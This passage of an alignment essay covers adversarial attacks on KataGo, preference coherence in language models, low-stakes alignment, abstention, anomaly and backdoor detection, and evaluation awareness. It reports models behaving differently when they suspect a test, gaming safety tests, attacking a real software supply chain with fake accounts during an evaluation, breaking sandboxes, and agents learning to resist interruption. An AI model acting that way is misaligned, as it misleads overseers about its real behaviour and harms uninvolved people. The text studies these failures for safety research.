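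Wang and colleagues trained adversaries solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversaries could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. Its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. When the researchers forbade such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

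A second adversary, trained with about 14% of KataGo's computation, used a *cyclic attack*, in which it got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. It also won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million, which can take over an hour per move even on expensive home computers. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until the move before it lost the ring.

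The adversary loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from its games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The expert even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, which would almost guarantee a win for a human professional.

### Defences against the Go attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions. The original attack stopped working, but Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further, and it won again with a slightly different version of the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later versions of this defence and two alternatives in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the second, they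 built a new Go program with a transformer in place of KataGo's usual type of network.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | cyclic, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
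| KataGo after nine rounds | cyclic, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer program | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rules then forbid it to recapture. This attack doesn't involve a ring, so training on rings could hardly have prevented it.

The defences made attacks harder. The new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of the same research, reports that the cyclic attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo had 65,536 visits. Each nine-round version also learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained against. To people, the new attacks look much like the old ones and are no harder to defend against, but what the programs had learned didn't carry over smoothly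 from one attack to the next.

Since the transformer was vulnerable too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against opponents with its own strength and way of reasoning never has to defend against this trap.

KataGo loses because it misjudges positions, and there is no sign that it has the cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) that a money pump exploits. It also couldn't learn from its losses, because the attackers played a fixed copy. A system that kept learning might do better. But the results do contradict the assumption that a superhuman agent will have found any weakness that we could find. They also show that training removed the losses it included but left very similar ones in place.

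### How consistent are language models' preferences?

Coherence can be tested more directly in language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked them to answer "A" or "B" for the one they would prefer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and combined the answers into a probability of choosing each outcome in the pair.

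They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcomes x and y have average utilities μₓ and μᵧ and variances σₓ² and σᵧ², the probability of choosing x is

Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ converts a position on the normal curve to a probability. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time. The better this formula fits all the answers, the closer the preferences are to a single ranking with some noise.

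Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more definite preferences and fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. When they sampled three outcomes at a time, the largest models' preferences formed a cycle less than 1% of the time. Choosing by coin flip would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so this is strong evidence of a fairly consistent ranking. They also trained a model's preferences to match those of a citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to scenarios outside the training data.

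Developers probably never trained these models on most of the pairs, so the results suggest that coherence can extend beyond the exact choices in training. We would expect this if the models calculate something like a score for each outcome. However, people often write about and rank similar things, so the outcomes may be somewhat familiar to the models.

A low rate of cycles also doesn't make a model hard to exploit. The 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so even a 1% rate would mean about 207,000 cycles, and one is enough for a money pump. But many of these cycles may involve outcomes that the model values almost equally, in which case it wouldn't pay much for each swap. Combining the model's answers from both orders of the options can hide another weakness. A model that always picked the first of two options would appear exactly indifferent between them, but someone who controlled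 the order could control its choice.

The study's biggest limitation is that the models stated their preferences without having to act on them. A model that says it prefers one outcome might not do anything to bring it about. The study therefore gives better evidence of consistent answers than of consistent pursuit of goals over long tasks.

### Do models fail systematically or at random?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether models' errors look like pursuit of a wrong goal or like random mistakes. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

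error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction. Unlike the earlier experiments with random seeds, this measure compares repeated runs of one trained model.

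The tasks included difficult science questions, real software problems and questions about AI safety. In all of them, the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer ones were considerably more incoherent, although about as accurate, so the trend isn't only due to harder questions taking longer.

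In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became less random on easy questions and tended to become more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. As these networks grew, most of their error came to be random. Giving models a larger reasoning budget or combining several attempts made errors less random.

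Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal. This counts against the prediction that greater capability always brings greater coherence. But error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as variance falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.04 and 0.06. Error-incoherence rises from 0.25 to 0.60, even though the larger model has less of both.

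The measure can also make a system that uses flexible means look purposeless. A robot that stole a different parcel each day would have high variance in its outcomes while pursuing the same goal. And since every task had a known right answer, the experiments mostly measured failures of ability and provide little evidence about what a model would do if it had a chance to gain power or avoid being shut down. The models tested date from 2025 and are much weaker than the best ones available at the end of 2026.

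### From coherence to danger

Coherence worries alignment researchers mainly because of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals would benefit from many of the same things, such as resources, information and staying switched on. Shah notes that Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, a classic statement of this idea, assumes from the start that AI systems have goals rather than deriving them from coherence.

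A simple model shows why so many goals would favour staying on. Suppose the robot can end up in only one state if people switch it off, but can choose among three others if it stays on. If we assign each state a random reward independently, the state with the highest reward is one of those three in three quarters of cases. The alignment researcher Alex Turner has proved more general results of this type for agents that plan far ahead.

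These results describe optimal policies for a given reward, so they apply to a trained system only where it competently pursues a reward. If the robot pursues deliveries only in the office, where nobody has ever tried to switch it off during an errand, we can't conclude that it would resist being switched off in the hospital. Training also doesn't choose goals at random, so even if resisting is optimal for three quarters of the possible rewards, that doesn't mean the robot has a three-quarters chance of resisting.

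A system can still be dangerous if it is coherent only in some situations. It only needs to pursue a goal competently in a situation where power or survival would help. The robot with circular preferences among hospital errands could still block a door to finish a single delivery. Similarly, KataGo beats almost everyone who plays normally, even though it loses to a trick that amateurs can learn.

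Longer and more varied training tasks are likely to include more of the situations that matter. Suppose there is a 1% chance at every step that someone interrupts a task, and an interrupted task earns nothing. An agent that never makes mistakes will finish 95% of five-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. Learning to prevent interruptions would barely raise its score on the short tasks but would nearly triple its score on the long ones. Training on the long tasks would then directly reward avoiding interruption, so the behaviour would be familiar to the agent.

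Training can reward a system for taking resources from others even if the system does so without detecting it. One participant in the discussion of Shah's essay imagines a chess program that searches so widely that the computer runs out of memory. The operating system shuts down other programs to free memory, which lets the chess program search further and win more often. Training could then reinforce searching widely early in the game, although the program has no information about any other software. This is a thought experiment, and nobody in the discussion reported a chess or Go program that had learned to do this.

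In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to learn how a test would score them, so they sought information and access as a means to another end. The defender who replied to Shah cites the attack as evidence that training on outcomes produces agents that pursue them. The attack shows agents doing this over many steps in a kind of task that probably resembled their training, but it doesn't show that one utility function would describe the same agents in other settings. The agents also differed in their reasons for joining the attack.

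Developers can also use long tasks to train an agent not to resist interruption. They can reward it for stopping when someone asks it to, or leave interrupted attempts out of the scoring so that preventing interruptions earns no extra reward. How far this habit generalises is as uncertain as for any other trained behaviour. A delivery robot that learned to stop for the manager in an office might not stop for a nurse in a hospital, even though it could complete deliveries there just as well.

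## Can continued training, abstention or testing close the gap?

Developers can keep training a system on new inputs as they appear, let it decline unfamiliar tasks, or test it on a wider range of inputs before release. Each method can extend a guarantee to some inputs the system never trained on, but only with further assumptions.

### Correcting mistakes as they happen

In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano describes a setting where average guarantees are enough. A situation is *low-stakes* if we care little about any small number of decisions and care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

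A robot that carries ordinary post comes close to this. If the company moves it to the hospital, it may take letters to the wrong wards for a week. Staff report the mistakes, the developers train it on them, and it improves. The hospital is now part of the training distribution, so a theorem that assumes only low average regret applies there too. But retraining produces a new policy, so researchers who studied the old network would have to check their findings again.

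Christiano also gives a formal definition. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and an aligned system makes every later decision. Let ρ be the most a single output can change Uₜ, and k the number of decisions that pass before the developers can deploy a model trained on the latest data. Over T decisions, the system should lose at most about ρk√T compared with an aligned system.

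To see why average performance is enough, suppose an aligned system makes every decision, and the real system then replaces it one decision at a time, starting with the first. Each replacement adds a loss equal to the difference in Uₜ between the aligned output and the real one, so the total loss is the sum of these differences. If the developers can score outputs by Uₜ, training that keeps the average difference small also keeps the total loss small.

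For *convex* losses, where gradient descent can't get stuck in a solution worse than the best one, the sum provably grows no faster than √T. Neural network losses aren't convex. Christiano expects a similar limit to hold for them, but he bases this on informal arguments and experiments.

For the post robot, we can measure losses in failed deliveries, so ρ is 1. If k is 100 and we ignore the constant in the formula, the limit over a million deliveries is 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 failures, or 0.1 per delivery. Over 100 million deliveries, the limit per delivery falls to 0.01. Suppose one wrong decision, such as wedging open a fire door, could destroy the hospital, and this would be as bad as a million failed deliveries. The robot would then have to make 10²⁰ deliveries before the limit fell to 0.01 per delivery.

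### One error in 10,000

Average regret hides such errors because it scores each decision from 0 to 1, so losing a letter and burning down a hospital both score 1. One irreversible error in 10,000 decisions adds only 0.0001 to the average, and few developers would worry about a rise from 0.0200 to 0.0201. Yet if each decision independently carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of such an error, the chance of at least one in 10,000 decisions is 63%.

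Retraining can't undo harm that has already happened, such as the loss of a hospital in a fire. An error can also damage the process meant to correct it, for example if a system deletes error reports or alters its own training data. Christiano's definition excludes this by requiring that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their training or seize resources from people. Whether a real system meets that requirement depends on its access and abilities, and can't be determined from its average regret.

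Low stakes don't make a system safe either. Christiano points out that the world could deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of which people understand. If the developers' scoring misses the harm in each change, retraining will reinforce the changes. One commenter on the essay now believes existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes problem, and adds that many accounts of AI risk depend on abrupt, irreversible changes, which the low-stakes setting leaves out.

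### Declining unfamiliar tasks

A *conservative classifier* approves an input only if it is similar enough to examples people have already approved. Otherwise it abstains, perhaps by asking a person. This could prevent an irreversible error on an unfamiliar input, as long as abstaining is safe.

One way to decide when to abstain is to compare P(x), the probability of an input in training, with Q(x), its probability in use. The developers choose a number d, and the system attempts input x with probability

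min(1, d × P(x)/Q(x)).

Attempted tasks then add to the average regret in use by at most d times the average regret in training. This bound resembles the transfer rule but improves on it, because developers choose d, whereas B depends on how the world has changed.

For example, suppose a robot fails at every delivery to the basement archive or the hospital and succeeds at all others. Archive deliveries make up 1% of its training, so its average regret in training is 0.01. The table shows what happens when the mix of tasks changes, with d = 5.

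| Task | Share in training | Share in use | Attempted | Left to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delivery | 99% | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Archive | 1% | 20% | 5% | 15% |
| Hospital | 0% | 5% | 0% | 5% |

The robot fails at 5% of all tasks, exactly the limit of 5 × 0.01, and leaves 20% to people. Without abstention it would fail at 25%. The developers can lower d to reduce failures further, but people then have to do more of the tasks.

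In practice, nobody knows the probability of a particular camera image. Neural networks can estimate it, but the estimates can be badly misleading. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained such networks on photographs of animals and vehicles. The networks then gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to pictures of animals and vehicles.

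*Towards Optimally Abstaining from Prediction with OOD Test Examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives a method that doesn't require these probabilities. The learner receives training examples with the correct answers and a batch of test examples without them. It considers the rules that fit the training examples well, and abstains where choosing the wrong one could cause a large loss. If each abstention adds c to the loss, the expected loss exceeds the usual guarantee for familiar data by at most c times the *statistical distance* between the training and test distributions. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For the tasks in the table it is 0.24, so with c = 0.1 the additional loss is at most 0.024.

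This approach would suit the robot that learned to take parcels to a shelf at the east end of a corridor. Once a porter moves the shelf, "go to the shelf" and "go to the east end" require opposite moves, so the robot can stop and ask. It only has to detect that the two goals conflict, even if it can't tell which one its developers intended.

The guarantee assumes that the same rule gives the correct answers in training and in use, and that this rule belongs to a family simple enough to learn from the available examples. If the family included every spliced policy, some candidates would disagree on each new input, so the learner would have to abstain every time. In a completely unfamiliar building, the statistical distance is 1, so the robot could ask for help every time and still satisfy the guarantee.

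The theory also assumes that the learner sees the test examples in advance and that its answers don't change which examples it gets. A robot sees its inputs one at a time, and its movements affect what it sees next. Abstaining can also do harm. A robot that stops in the doorway of a lift to wait for advice prevents anyone else from using the lift.

Abstention works better alongside continued training, because every answer a person gives can become a training example. But neither limits rare errors on familiar inputs. With d = 5, an irreversible error that happens once in 10,000 training tasks could happen five times in 10,000 tasks in use.

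### Detecting a different reason

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, proposed *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Researchers first explain why a system produces a certain output in training. When the system produces the same output on a new input, they check whether that explanation still accounts for it and flag the output if it doesn't.

Suppose a scanner on each recipient's desk records deliveries, and the robot chooses plans it predicts will produce the record "delivered". In the office, a plan produces that record by getting the parcel to the desk. In the hospital, the robot might find a plan in which something else sets off the scanner. A conservative classifier that compares buildings would stop every delivery in the hospital. An ideal anomaly detector would allow the real deliveries and flag only the false ones.

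The hard part is defining when two outputs have the same reason. Researchers can't fully explain large networks, so they have tested simpler substitutes. One method records a network's activations on trusted inputs and measures how far new activations differ from the usual pattern. In the earlier example of a probe that confused a busy lift with a lamp, this method would flag the new combination of signals when the bulb burns out, even though the probe gives the wrong answer. But a burnt-out bulb is harmless, and the method can't distinguish a harmless new reason from a dangerous one.

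In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a prompt. Their detector flagged untruthful answers with an AUROC of about 0.95, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In a 2024 research update, the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI reported that none of its more mechanistic techniques consistently beat simple comparisons of activations. Detection improved when the researchers could examine new inputs in batches. These experiments used planted errors in models much weaker than those of late 2026.

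Detection also has theoretical limits. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied a defender who has to recognize a backdoor's trigger when it arrives, which may be easier than finding the backdoor beforehand. They proved that any efficiently learnable class of functions has an efficient defence if the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all programs of reasonable size. An honest developer doesn't plant triggers, so this result doesn't rule out anomaly detection for ordinary networks.

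The usual safeguard for AI agents in 2026 is less ambitious. Developers typically have one AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The monitor can notice a suspicious reason if the agent writes it down, but AISI finds that several properties that make systems possible to monitor are weakening.

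### Tests that look like tests

Developers can also test a system on many more inputs before releasing it. But the results predict its behavior in use only if it responds to a test as it would to the real situation. It may not, because its behavior can depend on anything in its input, including signs that the situation is artificial.

Tests can guarantee low regret in use if they are realistic, but they guarantee almost nothing if they are easy to recognize. If test inputs and real ones are mixed in equal numbers, and the best possible method of telling them apart has accuracy a, then average regret in use can exceed average regret in the tests by at most 2a − 1. When a is 0.52, hardly better than guessing, a regret of 0.02 in the tests means at most 0.06 in use. When a is 0.9, the same test result means at most 0.82.

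Recent models often recognize, or at least suspect, that they are being tested. In a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. This figure alone doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use, because it might be just as suspicious in real use. It also doesn't show that the suspicion changed the model's behavior.

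In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic thinks this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

Anthropic also looked for unspoken awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how strongly an internal sense of being tested was connected to the model's choices. cheema (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6, which means a connection to a concrete choice or action, in 43% of transcripts. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, the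 scores don't show how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it became better or worse.

Awareness of being tested may have little effect on a model's behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. That same month, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone within months from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models.

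### Does it matter what a model thinks a test is for?

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, directly compared how six models at OpenAI behaved in tests and in real use. The tasks were long ones in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring.

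An experiment supported this explanation. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. For example, a model that thinks a test measures persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect at work. The tests made these models look less safe than they were, but another kind of test, or the same tests on another model, could make a model look safer than it is.

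peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a model for which simply mentioning a test seemed to matter. In a task that tempts models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it went only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and this comparison covers a single task. The added sentence also mentioned behaviour, so the model may have responded to what the benchmark measured, as in OpenAI's experiment.

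A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief that it was being tested therefore can't fully explain the attacks.

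Newer models have behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from models recognizing that they are being tested. Either would produce good test results, but they would lead to different behavior in the situations the tests are meant to predict.

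### Being in a test as a feature of training

Much of the training that shapes an AI agent's behaviour consists of exercises that someone designed and a grader scored. The rules "respect warnings" and "respect warnings in what looks like an exercise" may therefore fit the training record equally well. The same problem arose in CoinRun, where the agent learned to run to the right because the coin was always there. Being in a test is a feature of the training distribution, like the position of the coin, and may be absent in real use.

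Varying the subject of the tests doesn't separate these two rules, because an exercise about medical records and one about power stations are both exercises. To separate the rules, developers need evidence from situations that the system doesn't treat as exercises. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use provides some. Developers can also train on scored records of real use, which brings those situations into the training distribution.

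Continued training, abstention and testing can't close the gap for every situation that matters. To learn from real use how a system behaves when it could cause irreversible harm, developers would have to give it a real opportunity to cause that harm. A simulation avoids the danger, but the result depends on whether the system treats the simulation as real.

Developers might instead train a system to act the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its constitution for Claude, a document that describes how its models should behave. If a model achieved it, test results would be informative even if the model recognized every test. But tests alone can't establish that a model is consistent, because that claim is partly about how it behaves outside tests.

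### Does very broad training leave anything unfamiliar?

An optimist could reply that this matters much less for modern systems than for a robot trained in one office. A language model trains on a large part of the internet and then on a huge variety of tasks, so almost any situation should resemble something in its training.

Wider training greatly improved the agents in CoinRun and the model that learned taxi routes in Manhattan. A broadly trained model has also learned skills that it can combine in new situations.

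But the transfer rule depends on how common each input was in training, as well as on whether it occurred. Suppose the training distribution covers 1,000 kinds of task equally, and average regret is 0.02. The system could then fail completely on 20 kinds. If a customer uses it for only one kind, that kind is 1,000 times as common in use as in training, so B is 1,000 and the rule guarantees nothing. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 in use, the training average would have to be 0.0001. Broader training leaves fewer inputs with zero probability, but it also makes each kind it covers rarer.

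Skills shared across tasks make complete failure on one kind of task less likely than this calculation allows. This is an argument from inductive bias, so its support has to come from experiments rather than the theorems.

Developers can get a better guarantee by measuring each kind of task separately. If regret is at most 0.02 on each of the 1,000 kinds, it is at most 0.02 on any mixture of them, as long as the tasks within each kind are distributed as they were in the measurements. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails on less than 1% of tasks of one kind takes about 300 successes in a row. Covering 1,000 kinds therefore takes about 300,000 tests, which is practical for many software tasks.

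The number of tests grows quickly if combinations of features matter. Twenty features that can each be present or absent give about a million kinds of task, which would need over 300 million tests. Irreversible errors are even harder to test for. To keep the chance of one such error below 1% over a million decisions, the risk per decision must be no more than about 1 in 100 million. Confirming this takes about 300 million decisions without an error, even for a single kind of task.

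Testing more kinds of task doesn't reveal the effect of a feature that all the tests share. If a system behaves differently when it thinks nobody is testing it, developers could test it on all million kinds of task and still not know how it behaves in use.
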